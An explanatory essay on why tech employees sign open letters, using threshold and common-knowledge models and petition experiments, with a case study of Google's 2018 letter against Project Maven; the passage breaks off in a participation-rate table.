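# Employee open letters and worker coordination at technology firms

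## Why employees put their names to a public letter

Employees who object to something their company is doing sometimes put the objection in a letter, collect colleagues' signatures and share it. The best-known letters of this kind in recent years have come from US technology firms. Three of them show most of the range: a protest signed by a minority of employees, a threat signed by nearly all of them, and an appeal signed by thirteen people.

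In spring 2018, Google employees sent a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw the company from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to analyse footage from military drones. About 4,000 employees signed it, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), and a dozen people resigned. In June, a Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not seek to extend the contract, though work under it would continue into 2019.

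The board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Three days later, staff threatened in a public letter to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

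On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They called on AI companies to stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risk, and to let staff take such concerns to boards, regulators and the public. Because they wanted lasting commitments from the whole industry rather than the reversal of one decision, no single date marks their success or failure.

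### What counts as an open letter

Here, an open letter is a statement that people address to an employer or a government and make visible to others, with their signatures or a signature count attached. Those others can be colleagues, so the Maven letter already qualified while it was circulating inside Google, where employees could read and sign it. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) made it public on 4 April, when it had more than 3,100 signatures.

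A private complaint to a manager may use the same words as a public letter, but no colleague learns of it. An internal survey gathers many opinions at once, but the employer usually holds the results, and people who tick a box have not committed themselves in front of others.

Employees who sign a letter keep working, unlike strikers, though they can threaten to stop. Google's staff used both methods in 2018. That November, some 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment in what *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes as a one-day strike. A union vote, unlike a letter, has legal force. In the United States, a union normally has to win a majority in an election overseen by the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, and the employer must then bargain with it. Letter-writers need no majority, and no law obliges the employer to answer them.

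A whistleblower reveals something the employer has kept from the public, whereas most signers of open letters take a position on facts that are already public. The right-to-warn letter was about whistleblowing, but its signers disclosed no secrets in it. They complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

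### Two reasons to stay silent

An employee who objects alone is easy to punish or ignore. Many colleagues may share the objection but stay silent for the same reasons, so a decision that most of the staff dislike can meet no opposition. Two separate obstacles can cause this silence, and a signature count helps with only one of them.

Free riding is the obstacle economists know best. If the letter works, everyone who wanted the change benefits, whether or not they signed, so each employee has a reason to let others take the risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the problem is implicit in Thomas Hobbes's writing on the authority of the state and explicit in the work of David Hume. Hume observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the work to the rest.

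The other obstacle is lack of assurance. The employee would sign if others did, and holds back only for fear of being the only one. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, calls situations like this coordination problems and distinguishes them from free riding. Overcoming free riding requires changing what people want or what they stand to lose, whereas people in a coordination problem already want to take part but aren't confident that others will.

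Two hypothetical engineers, Ruth and Omar, both want their employer to drop a contract. Each must decide whether to sign a public letter without knowing what the other will do. The table gives Ruth's payoffs, where 4 represents the status quo, and Omar's mirror hers. The numbers come from a course handout on Chwe's *Rational Ritual*, where the players are two co-workers deciding whether to get off a bus.

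| | Assurance: Omar signs | Assurance: Omar stays silent | Free riding: Omar signs | Free riding: Omar stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth signs | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Ruth stays silent | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The two halves differ only in the payoff to an employee who stays silent while the other signs. Under assurance, the employer gives way only if both sign, so if Omar signs alone, nothing changes and Ruth stays at 4. Under free riding, Omar's signature is enough to win, so Ruth can stay silent and get what she wanted at no risk. That is worth 7 to her, against 6 if she signs too and shares the exposure. A lone signer gets 0 in either case, because all of the employer's displeasure falls on one person.

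Suppose Ruth thinks Omar will sign with probability *p*. Under assurance, signing is worth 6*p* to her on average and silence is worth 4, so she signs if *p* is above two-thirds. At even odds, signing is worth only 3, so she stays silent even though she and Omar want the same thing. If she sees Omar's signature, *p* becomes 1 and she signs.

Under free riding, silence is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. Signing would be better only if *p* were greater than 4/3, which is impossible for a probability. News about Omar can reduce the advantage of silence from 4 points to 1, but it cannot eliminate it.

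Letter-writers may face either a free-rider problem or an assurance problem. *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn, 1996) distinguishes the two by how the benefit grows as people join. When little happens until many have joined, a half-supported effort is worth little to anyone, including those who stayed out. Each person then gains more by joining the others than by leaving the effort to them, which turns the free-rider problem into an assurance problem. A threat to resign fits this pattern, since an employer can replace ten people more easily than seven hundred.

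Once 4,000 people at a very large company have signed a protest letter, one more signature changes almost nothing, which encourages free riding. People probably keep signing because the risk to each signer shrinks too. When signing carries almost no risk, weak motives may be enough, such as wanting to be on the record or to keep the good opinion of the colleagues they sit near.

Unions have stronger remedies for free riding than open letters do. The economist Mancur Olson pointed to private benefits that only members receive, such as discounted insurance. An open letter offers no such benefits, but listing signers' names rather than just a count may discourage free riding a little, because colleagues can see who hasn't signed.

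### Thresholds, costs and what everyone knows

A person's *threshold* is the number of other signers they must see, or expect, before signing. Ruth needed to see one, so her threshold was one. In Chwe's account of political protest, militants turn out even when few others do, while moderates wait for a crowd. This variation in thresholds allows early signatures to bring in later ones.

Much of the variation comes from what signers expect to lose, whether a promotion, the job itself, equity or standing with colleagues. This can differ widely even between two people on the same team. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 American tech-worker organisers and heard that colleagues on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's immigration status to the employer, had to be careful about supporting a union openly. The right-to-warn signatures fit this pattern.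 Four of the five signers who still worked at an AI company withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had left.

American law reduces some of this risk, at least on paper. Employees without a union may still engage in "concerted activity", which the National Labor Relations Board's *Employee Rights* defines as two or more employees acting for mutual aid or protection regarding terms and conditions of employment. The Board's *Concerted Activity* lists examples such as circulating a petition for better hours and going to the media together about problems at work, and an employer may not discipline anyone for either. A letter against a weapons contract, or about the dangers of a future AI system, fits that definition much less clearly than a petition about hours. The National Labor Relations Act also generally excludes supervisors. Some of the organisers whom Sum and colleagues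 interviewed thought the protection was weak even where it applied, because an employer who can dismiss people for any reason rarely has to admit the real reason.

The *participation rate* is the number of signers divided by the number of people who could have signed. It can reverse the impression that raw totals give. Google's letter had several times as many signatures as OpenAI's, but 747 of 770 people at OpenAI signed, or 97%. Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018) put the first 3,100 Google signatures at "not quite 5%" of the workforce. Nobody can calculate a meaningful rate for the right-to-warn letter, because former staff of several companies were also eligible to sign.

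A fact is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone has heard. When one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows.

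Employees who each privately dislike a contract may not know that their colleagues dislike it too, and people can misjudge one another's views badly. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation while 72% believed that most white people in their area did. If employees are similarly mistaken about their colleagues, a poll that only management sees will not correct the mistake, but a count on a page that all staff can open might, because anyone who looks at it knows that colleagues can look too.

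Some experimental evidence supports the idea that this affects behaviour. Thomas and colleagues (2014) had participants choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. More of them took the risk when the opportunity was common knowledge between the two than when each merely knew of it. Their choice had the same structure as Ruth's, though playing a laboratory game for small sums is very different from risking a job.

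### Why technology firms

This reasoning applies outside technology too. Schoolteachers could use open letters just as well, but many have a union to speak for them. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 32.5% of US workers in education, training and library occupations belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 6.6% in the information industry and 1.3% in professional and technical services. Neither industry category matches "tech" exactly (information includes film studios and telephone companies), but the gap is large enough that the mismatch matters little.

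Building a union is also slow, and in the United States it has to be done company by company. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that US law kept overseas colleagues out of the bargaining unit, and that management used the split to help defeat the union. Anyone can sign a letter, including staff abroad and people too senior to join a union. At OpenAI the signers included Ilya Sutskever, a member of the board whose decision the letter attacked.

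Scarce skills give signers some leverage. Belfield attributes the early successes of AI activism largely to bargaining power, and quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind: "There aren't enough researchers to go around". During the OpenAI dispute, Microsoft promised jobs to any staff who wanted to follow Altman, and the head of Salesforce publicly offered to match their pay. But Belfield was writing in 2020 about AI specialists, and not every employee has this advantage. Several of the organisers Sum and colleagues interviewed for their 2025 study, including engineers, were out of work, some for well over a year.

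Internal message boards and company-wide meetings also make it easy to circulate a letter and see who supports it. According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, Google had encouraged employees to speak out from its early days, and they had petitioned on other issues before Maven. One of Sum and colleagues' interviewees became more comfortable supporting a union after seeing co-workers do so on Slack, the workplace chat service. This is a single recollection, but it is what the assurance account would predict. However, the employer controls these channels, and another interviewee's company shut down its Slack for several weeks after learning of union activity.

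Pay in equity is the most ambiguous of the four features. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put average stock compensation at OpenAI at $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Employees with that much stock have a strong reason to act together when they think directors are about to wreck the company, but an equally strong reason to keep quiet when they would be criticizing the company itself. The first commitment that the right-to-warn signers asked for was that firms not retaliate against critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit".

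## How a visible signature count brings in the next signer

Ruth would sign only after seeing one other signature, so her threshold was one. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), worked out what happens when people in a group have different thresholds. His running example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes and any other choice between two actions whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each one. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, because they are easier to dismiss and so risk more by being among only a few strikers.

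### One person in a hundred

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, one person will break a window whatever the others do, so his threshold is 0. Another will join in once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to someone who needs to see 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until it includes all 100.

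If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks his window, but nobody will follow a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds have 99 members in common, yet a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone vandal among respectable citizens in the other. Granovetter argued that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does.

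He wrote the process as an equation. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. By the next step, everyone with a threshold at or below *r*(*t*) has joined, so *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody outside the crowd has a threshold low enough to join.

This fragility is not limited to the artificial case of evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. When it was below about 12.2, the riot stalled at around six people or fewer. Just above that value, nearly everyone joined. A wider spread gives more people very low thresholds, and at some point enough of them join to meet the thresholds of the large group in the middle. Two workforces with the same average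 willingness to sign could therefore differ greatly in how many people sign, from six in one to almost everyone in the other.

Chance also affects how many people join. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37% would contain no instigator, and another 14% would contain one instigator but nobody willing to follow a single person. About half the crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none, although they came from the same population as the others. If a letter gathers many signatures at one company and few at another, the staff of the first are not necessarily angrier.

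### A firm of 1,000

The same thing happens at a more realistic scale in a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees. Twenty will sign a letter regardless, 320 will never sign, and the other 660 fall into three groups that each need to see a different number of signatures before signing. In a second version of the company, ten of the people who needed to see 20 signatures have decided never to sign.

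| Signatures they need to see | Employees in the original firm | Count after they decide | Employees in the changed firm | Count after they decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| 75 | 200 | 280 | 200 | 70 |
| 250 | 400 | 680 | 400 | 70 |
| Will never sign | 320 | 680 | 330 | 70 |

In the original firm, the count runs 20, 80, 280, 680 and then stops, because everyone left is a refuser. In the changed firm, it stops at 70, because the next 200 people won't sign until it reaches 75. Only ten people in a thousand have changed their minds, but participation has fallen from 68% to 7%. Six would have been enough, since the count would then have stopped at 74. Management would probably read 680 signatures as a revolt and 70 as a fringe complaint, although 99% of the staff feel the same in both cases.

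The number of signatures at the changed firm could also settle at 670. If that many people had already signed, each would be satisfied with the number of colleagues who had joined them, and nobody would want to withdraw. The count stops at 70 only because it started from zero. At the original firm, the count would not stop early, because any number below 680 is enough to bring in another signer.

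The arithmetic assumes that everybody sees the same number and gives every signature equal weight. Granovetter dropped the equal weighting by letting friends count double. A person who joins once half of a crowd of 100 has joined would otherwise stay out when only 48 have. But if she has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are among the 48, she counts 63 participants out of a weighted total of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. When he added random friendships to the crowd of 100 with evenly spaced thresholds, his simulations usually ended with a single rioter, because people were no longer all responding to the same total. A company-wide letter might likewise stall in a department where few people know anyone who has signed.

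### Signing on condition

A conditional pledge can help a stalled letter gain signatures. Suppose the organisers start again and promise to publish nobody's name unless at least 75 others have signed too. The 20 employees who would sign regardless and the 50 who need to see 20 names all sign. The 200 who need 75 can now sign as well, because their names will be published only if at least 75 others are too. That makes 270 names. The 400 who need 250 hold back at first, since the promise guarantees them only 75. When the organisers publish the 270 names, those 400 see that their threshold has been met and sign, which brings the total to 670.

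The pledge removes the need for someone to go first without changing anyone's threshold. The trigger doesn't have to be exact. In this firm, any trigger from 75 to 669 other signers eventually leads to 670 names. A trigger of 50 would attract only the original 70 people, and the letter would stall after it was published. With a trigger of 700, no letter would appear.

With only two people, a pledge can even overcome free riding. Suppose Ruth and Omar each promise to sign only if the other does. If Ruth keeps quiet to avoid exposure, Omar's signature lapses and she is left with the status quo, which is worth 4 to her. She would have got 6 if both had signed, and she can no longer get the 7 that came from letting him sign alone. This works because the pledge needs both of them. Among 270 people with a trigger of 75, no one person is indispensable, so an employee who mainly hopes that others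 will do the work can still leave it to them.

A pledge requires trust in whoever holds the list. If the names leak when there are only 40, those 40 people carry a risk that most of them had refused to take. The organisers also need to check that the signers are employees, without showing the list to anyone who could confirm it. Pledges of this kind have existed outside companies for some time. *Social information and political participation on the internet* (Margetts, John and colleagues, 2011) mentions PledgeBank, a website where people could see what others were willing to do if enough people joined them.

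### Four things a count can do

Granovetter did not explain why people have the thresholds they do. A rising count can change an employee's mind in at least four ways, each with different implications for who will respond and when.

The most obvious way a visible count attracts signers is by spreading the risk of retaliation. Suppose an employer is prepared to dismiss five signers, picked at random, as a warning. With 20 names on the letter, each signer has a 25% chance of being dismissed. With 80 names the chance is about 6%, with 280 just under 2%, and with 680 less than 1%. Most of the drop comes early, so if risk is what holds people back, the first hundred signatures should do more to attract others than the next five hundred. The count should matter most to people with the most to lose, and less to those who can sign anonymously, as some of the right-to-warn signers did. In practice,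 an employer is more likely to single out the organisers than to pick at random, so the people who sign first may gain little safety from those who follow.

A count can also raise the chance of success. An engineer who believes that 500 signatures would change the chief executive's mind has a strong reason to be the 500th signer, and much less reason to be the 50th or the 2,000th. Signatures should then come faster as the count nears the number people think they need, and slow down afterward. This is the only one of the four effects that can easily reverse and discourage signing, since an engineer who thinks the letter is likely to succeed without her may decide to stay out of trouble.

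The count may also show employees what their colleagues think. The economist Timur Kuran, who wrote about the East European revolutions of 1989, argued that people misstate their views in public when they fear the consequences of honesty. A regime can then look secure until shortly before it falls, because each opponent sees only other people's pretended support. Employees who praise a contract in meetings and complain about it at home are similarly misled by one another. When colleagues sign, they learn that more people share their objections than they had thought.

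Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist who studied the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989 to 1991, focused on what people learn about a regime from protest. Each citizen knows a little about how badly the regime governs, and turnout pools what they know. Observers discount the people who would have protested anyway, so a modest number of moderates can be more persuasive than a large number of militants. Similarly, an employee who knows nothing about a military contract might dismiss a letter from the usual activists but worry about one from the engineers who built the system.

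On either account, the effect of a signature count should depend on how it compares with what a person expected. Three hundred signatures would encourage someone who expected 50 and discourage someone who expected 1,000. Lohmann's account also predicts that some people will change their view of the contract without signing the letter.

Finally, a count can pressure reluctant employees to sign. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom had no great wish to break the law but did so together because none could admit his reluctance without losing status. This kind of pressure should work even on employees who disagree with a letter, provided their colleagues can see whether they have signed. The share of their immediate team that has signed should matter more than the company-wide total, and the pressure should grow as participation nears 100%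 and the holdouts become few enough to name. Signatures obtained this way are probably a poor guide to who would carry out a threat to resign.

### Why a private tally does less

In Granovetter's simplest model, organisers who keep the list private and tell each employee separately that 80 people have signed do as well as those who post it publicly, because people respond only to the number. Real employees also think about what others will do next. If the 80 signatures are on a page that all staff can open, an employee who won't sign until 250 others have can reason that other cautious colleagues are looking at the same figure, and that some of them are about to sign. If an organiser has told her the number privately, she doesn't know who else has heard it.

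A four-person example from Chwe's work on common knowledge shows the difference exactly. Adapted to a letter, it has Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev working around a square table, each willing to sign if at least two of the others do. Each has confided in the two people sitting next to them, but not in the person opposite. Ann knows that Ben and Dev are willing, which makes three people including her, and three is enough. But Ben doesn't know whether Dev is willing, and Ann doesn't know whether Cara is. If Cara were unwilling, Ben would know of only one other willing person, Ann, and wouldn't sign. Ann therefore can't rely on Ben or, for the same reason, on Dev. All four reason this way, so nobody signs, although they would all like to. A notice listing the four names would solve the problem.

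A letter with no visible tally would collect even fewer signatures. Granovetter borrows Robert Merton's term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where people have already acted but keep it quiet, so others don't notice that their thresholds have been reached. In the original firm of 1,000, the 20 committed employees would sign, everyone else would see no signatures, and the letter would end with 20 names instead of 680.

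The employer can also see a public count. Once a manager and an objector have both seen the page, the manager can't credibly tell the objector in private that nobody else minds. But a public count also shows when a letter is failing. If a letter stays at 20 names for a week, people may conclude that the objection is weaker than it is. Organisers therefore have a reason to collect the first batch of names quietly and publish only when the number is large enough to impress people.

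### What happened when petition signers saw the count

The closest experimental evidence comes from online petitions, where researchers can control or record what people see. Margetts and colleagues recruited 668 people and asked them to consider six petitions on international issues, such as climate change and cluster bombs. A control group of 173 saw no signature counts. The other 495 saw two petitions with more than a million signatures, two with a medium number and two with fewer than 100. For this group, the researchers randomized the order of the petitions and which count each one showed. The counts were real, taken from different existing petitions on the same subjects. To say that they were willing to sign, participants had to enter their name, email and address.

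The control group agreed to sign 61.5% of the petitions. People who saw a count above a million agreed to sign 66.7%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Signing was 0.9 points lower with low counts and 1.9 points higher with medium counts, but neither difference could be distinguished from zero. No employee letter could come close to a million signatures. On the other hand, the participants had no boss to fear and didn't know how many people could have signed, so they could not take reassurance about retaliation from a count or infer from it that most of their peers agreed.

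Margetts and colleagues also invited participants to give 20 pence of their fee to each cause. The counts had no significant effect on donations, even when they exceeded a million. This was the only part of the experiment in which support cost participants money, though giving 20 pence is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

Experiments on real petitions have had similar results. In an early field experiment on Change.org, a commercial petition site, researchers picked 200 new petitions and added a dozen signatures to half of them at random. The extra names made no significant difference to how many people signed afterwards. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) suspected that the sample had been too small and ran the experiment again. This time they found a small effect, and they concluded that popularity figures may have only a minor influence on a petition's final support. Twelve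 signatures from strangers are a weak test of Granovetter's model, though, because the effect of extra names depends on where the count has stalled. In the invented firm, five more names would prompt further signatures on a letter stuck at 70 but not on one stuck at 40.

*A Field-Experimental Study of Emergent Mobilization in Online Collective Action* (2015), also based on Change.org, gives the theory more support on one point. Similar petitions ended up with very different numbers of signatures, as the model would predict, but the signatures did not build up in the way that theories of tipping points had led the researchers to expect.

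Making popularity more prominent can also shift signatures between petitions without increasing the total. In March 2012, the British government's petition site began showing on its homepage the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. Officials expected more people to sign, with no change in which petitions they chose. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) compared signatures before and after the change. The daily total did not rise, but the Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every petition received equal support and 1 if a single petition received all of it, rose from 0.85 to 0.92. The petition at the top of the list gained between 4 and 11 more signatures an hour, relative to its own earlier average, than the one in second place.

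This was a before-and-after comparison on a site whose novelty was wearing off, so the flat total of signatures is weaker evidence than the change in how concentrated they were. Hale and colleagues think many visitors came looking for something to sign and chose from what the site showed them. An employee letter rarely competes with 20,000 others, and its organisers need to bring in new signers, which the list apparently failed to do.

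The growth of petitions over time is even harder to reconcile with a slow cascade. If most people have middling thresholds, the count should rise slowly at first, speed up when it reaches those thresholds and then level off, in an S-shaped curve. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) recorded the signatures on 19,789 British petitions every hour for 18 months and found no slow start. Half the petitions never got more than one signature. Those that reached 100,000 within three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours. The paper also estimated how many new signatures each existing one brought in, and found that this effect had almost vanished ten hours after launch.

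One explanation is that signing a petition takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk, so a huge number of people will sign even if hardly anyone else has, and the difficulty is reaching them while the petition is fresh. Signing a letter to one's own employer is riskier, so how many others have already signed may matter more. Nobody has measured this directly, and the donation result is a reason not to assume it.

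If people sign to help a petition succeed, they should lose interest once it has, and evidence from Britain fits this prediction well. British petitions needed 100,000 signatures to qualify for a parliamentary debate, and Yasseri and colleagues found that they rarely grew much after passing that mark. An earlier version of the petition site set a target of 500 for an official reply, and *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (2013) reports that signers became less eager at just that point. An employee letter seldom has a published target, but its supporters may also lose interest once they believe that management is about to give in.

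### When a larger crowd kept people at home

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested the effect of expected turnout on joining a protest, which is riskier than signing a petition. Hong Kong's democrats marched every year on 1 July against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they thought would. In fact, 17% planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks later they asked everyone whether they had gone. A total of 1,234 students completed all three stages.

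Students became less likely to march when they learned that turnout would be higher than they had guessed, and more likely when they learned it would be lower. Among those who had guessed below 17%, hearing the true figure raised the turnout they expected by about 4.5 percentage points, and their own turnout fell by 2.1 points. Among those who had guessed too high, expected turnout fell by 9.5 points and their own rose by 6.4.

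If the same held for letters, a rising signature count would discourage people from signing. Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons for their result. The students may have been free riding. They also thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a crackdown. And some may have marched to show how committed they were, which is easier in a small crowd. Students who turned out after learning that the march would be smaller than expected had more radical friends than other marchers did.

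The result depends on only 37 students, the 3% who marched. Based on the published percentages, among students who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who heard the true figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not hear it. Among those who had guessed too low, the same calculation gives 8 of 585 and 10 of 288, a difference that is significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. Still, the effect appeared separately in two groups that received opposite news. The obvious sources of bias, such as students wanting to please the researchers or taking a high figure as a sign that the cause was good, would have pushed turnout the other way.

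Cantoni and colleagues think the effect of a crowd depends on the kind of protest. Crowds put people off joining Hong Kong's July march, but the march was part of a long campaign under a government that still protected basic rights of assembly, so missing one had few consequences. They expect people to follow the crowd more readily in a single confrontation that will end with either the ruler or the movement defeated. A threat to resign within days looks more like such a confrontation, while a protest letter at a company where staff write one every year looks more like the July march, so the letter's organisers might do better to say that they are short of names.

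The students also heard about intentions, which did not commit anyone to marching, and most people did not act on them: 17% planned to march and 3% did. A colleague who has signed a letter has already taken a risk, and so should offer more reassurance than a student who only plans to march.

### Why a fast-rising count does not prove a cascade

When a letter gathers hundreds of names in a day, people may be responding to the same event rather than to one another, even if the result looks like a cascade. Granovetter quotes Max Weber's example of a street on which everyone opens an umbrella when it starts to rain. If most people have thresholds of zero, meaning they would join even if no one else had, or would never join at all, his model adds nothing to the explanation. The OpenAI letter's count climbed within a single day, but nearly all the staff had just received the same alarming news,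 so signers could have been responding to the news or to one another.

The shape of the curve can't always show whether the count brought in signers. Suppose that in the invented firm 680 people would sign regardless of the count, and that each hour 60% of those who haven't yet opened the email open it. The count runs 408, 571, 636, rising fast at first and then more slowly, which is easy to tell apart from the cascade's 20, 80, 280, 680. Now suppose that the news travels by word of mouth. Twenty people sign, and every new signer tells three colleagues who haven't heard and who would have signed anyway. The count runs 20, 80, 260 and then, as the firm runs out of willing people, 680. This is almost identical to the cascade, even though the count influenced nobody.

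In *The Message or the Messenger?*, Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017) used only the timing of signatures to try to infer how petitions had spread. They studied 3,682 petitions to the Obama White House, of which 59 reached the number of signatures required for a reply. They reasoned that a petition that depends on announcements from a few well-connected people would grow in isolated spikes, while one that passes from person to person would grow more smoothly. Spikes accounted for about 15% of the signatures on successful petitions and 22% on the others. Among successful petitions, 68% gained more signatures on their second day than on their first, compared with 38% of the others.

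So the petitions that succeeded probably spread more from person to person. But a friend who forwards a petition may only be letting people know that it exists, and the timing doesn't show whether they would have signed just as readily with the count hidden. A letter's organisers can also produce a surge in signatures by messaging colleagues one by one, even if nobody sees the count. *When Treatments Are Tweets* (Coppock, Guess and Ternovski, 2016) reports two experiments on the Twitter followers of a campaigning organisation, in which private messages were highly effective at raising support for a petition and public tweets had no effect.

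Granovetter suggested inferring people's thresholds from the order in which they joined, so that the 81st signer has a threshold of 80. He admitted that this is close to circular, and that chance events also affect the order. For example, the 81st signer may have signed later because of a meeting. A better test is whether thresholds estimated in one place predict what happens in another. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used contraception. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to forecast the other five. The model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when it could explain less than half of the variation in individual thresholds, and much better when it could explain more. However, some of the information behind the good forecasts may have dated from after the women's decisions.

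The most useful record of a letter would include page visits as well as signatures. An employee who opened the page at 60 names, left, and came back to sign at 300 behaved as though she had a threshold number of signatures. One who signed within a minute of first opening it, whatever the count, probably had no threshold, or the count had already passed it. A survey taken before the letter appeared, asking employees whether they objected and how many colleagues they thought agreed, would show whether late signers had underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them.

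An experiment would be more conclusive. The organisers could show the running count to some offices, chosen at random, and hide it from the others. Colleagues in different offices talk, which would make the comparison less clear, but the two explanations predict such different results that some difference should still be visible. In the invented firm, with the count hidden, 680 people would still sign if everyone is simply reacting to the news, but only 20 would if they are reacting to one another.

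## The Google letter against Project Maven and what a minority can do

In 2018, about one in twenty Google employees signed the letter against Project Maven, and the company still gave up a contract that its executives had spent three months defending. It isn't possible to tell how many employees signed because others had, since no one compared offices that could see the signature count with offices that couldn't.

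The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its analysts had more drone video than they could watch. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) describes the first task as developing computer-vision software to help them review it. Google joined that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia firm, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Executives were already nervous about publicity, according to emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, called the contract "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but Google never did.

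A few teams knew about the contract from the start, and some of their members objected. One organiser, under the pseudonym Kim, told the writer Ben Tarnoff that the objectors first raised the issue through official channels and with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. When that failed, they described the project on the company's internal social network. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that most staff outside the cloud division knew nothing about the contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it.

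Greene replied to the post, saying that Maven was strictly non-offensive, and many colleagues challenged her in the comments. This encouraged the objectors, who helped write a letter to Sundar Pichai. The Software Ethics Casebook reprints parts of the letter, including its two demands: that Google cancel Maven, and that it adopt and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

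### From 100 names to nearly 5,000

Kim remembered about 100 signatures on the first night and 1,000 within 24 hours. That day, Greene defended the contract at the weekly all-hands meeting. An employee said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice staff had outside the meeting. Google co-founder Sergey Brin answered that being allowed to ask was her voice. Another 500 or 600 people signed that day, and about 1,000 more the next. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when it reached the press on 4 April and nearly 4,000 by mid-May, according to Gizmodo (2018). The final count was nearly 5,000, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019).

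The jump from 100 to 1,000 signatures could have been a cascade, but most readers of a letter posted in the evening would not see it until the next morning anyway. The second jump came straight after a meeting that had annoyed people, so nobody can separate the effect of the count from that of the meeting. The comments under the original post had also shown objectors that many colleagues agreed with them. Before the campaign, Kim said, people were upset about Maven but felt "out there on their own". If Kim was right, then before anyone signed the letter, the post had already provided much of the reassurance that a signature count is supposed to give.

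When the letter became public, Google said that most of the signatures had come in before it had explained the project. If Google meant Greene's appearance at the all-hands meeting, the claim is inconsistent with Kim's figures, which show about 1,000 people signing before the meeting and some 1,500 by the end of the following day. Google may instead have meant the three two-hour meetings on Maven that it announced a couple of weeks later, one each for its American, European and Asian offices. In that case the claim is probably true, but the letter still grew from 3,100 names in early April to nearly 5,000. Some of what executives told staff was also wrong. Greene had put the contract at $9 million, and she admitted in June that this was not the real figure.

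Kim did not tell Tarnoff whether every employee could see the signers' names or only the total. The organisers at least knew who had signed, because they sent all the signers updates through an announcement list. Shane and Wakabayashi reported that dozens of senior engineers had signed, but the public saw only a total. Signers were therefore fairly safe from being identified by outsiders, though they could hardly count on staying anonymous to managers, who ran the systems on which the letter circulated.

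The announcement list also gave signers things to do next, none of which required thousands of people. One group tracked resignations. Another submitted questions about Maven to every all-hands meeting and got colleagues to vote them up so that executives would have to answer. A third made jokes about the project on Memegen, Google's internal meme generator, and Kim said executives began to use the memes to gauge discontent.

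### One employee in twenty

At the end of March 2018, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 85,050 employees. The table uses that number throughout.

| When | Signatures | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|
| First night | About 100 | 0.1% |
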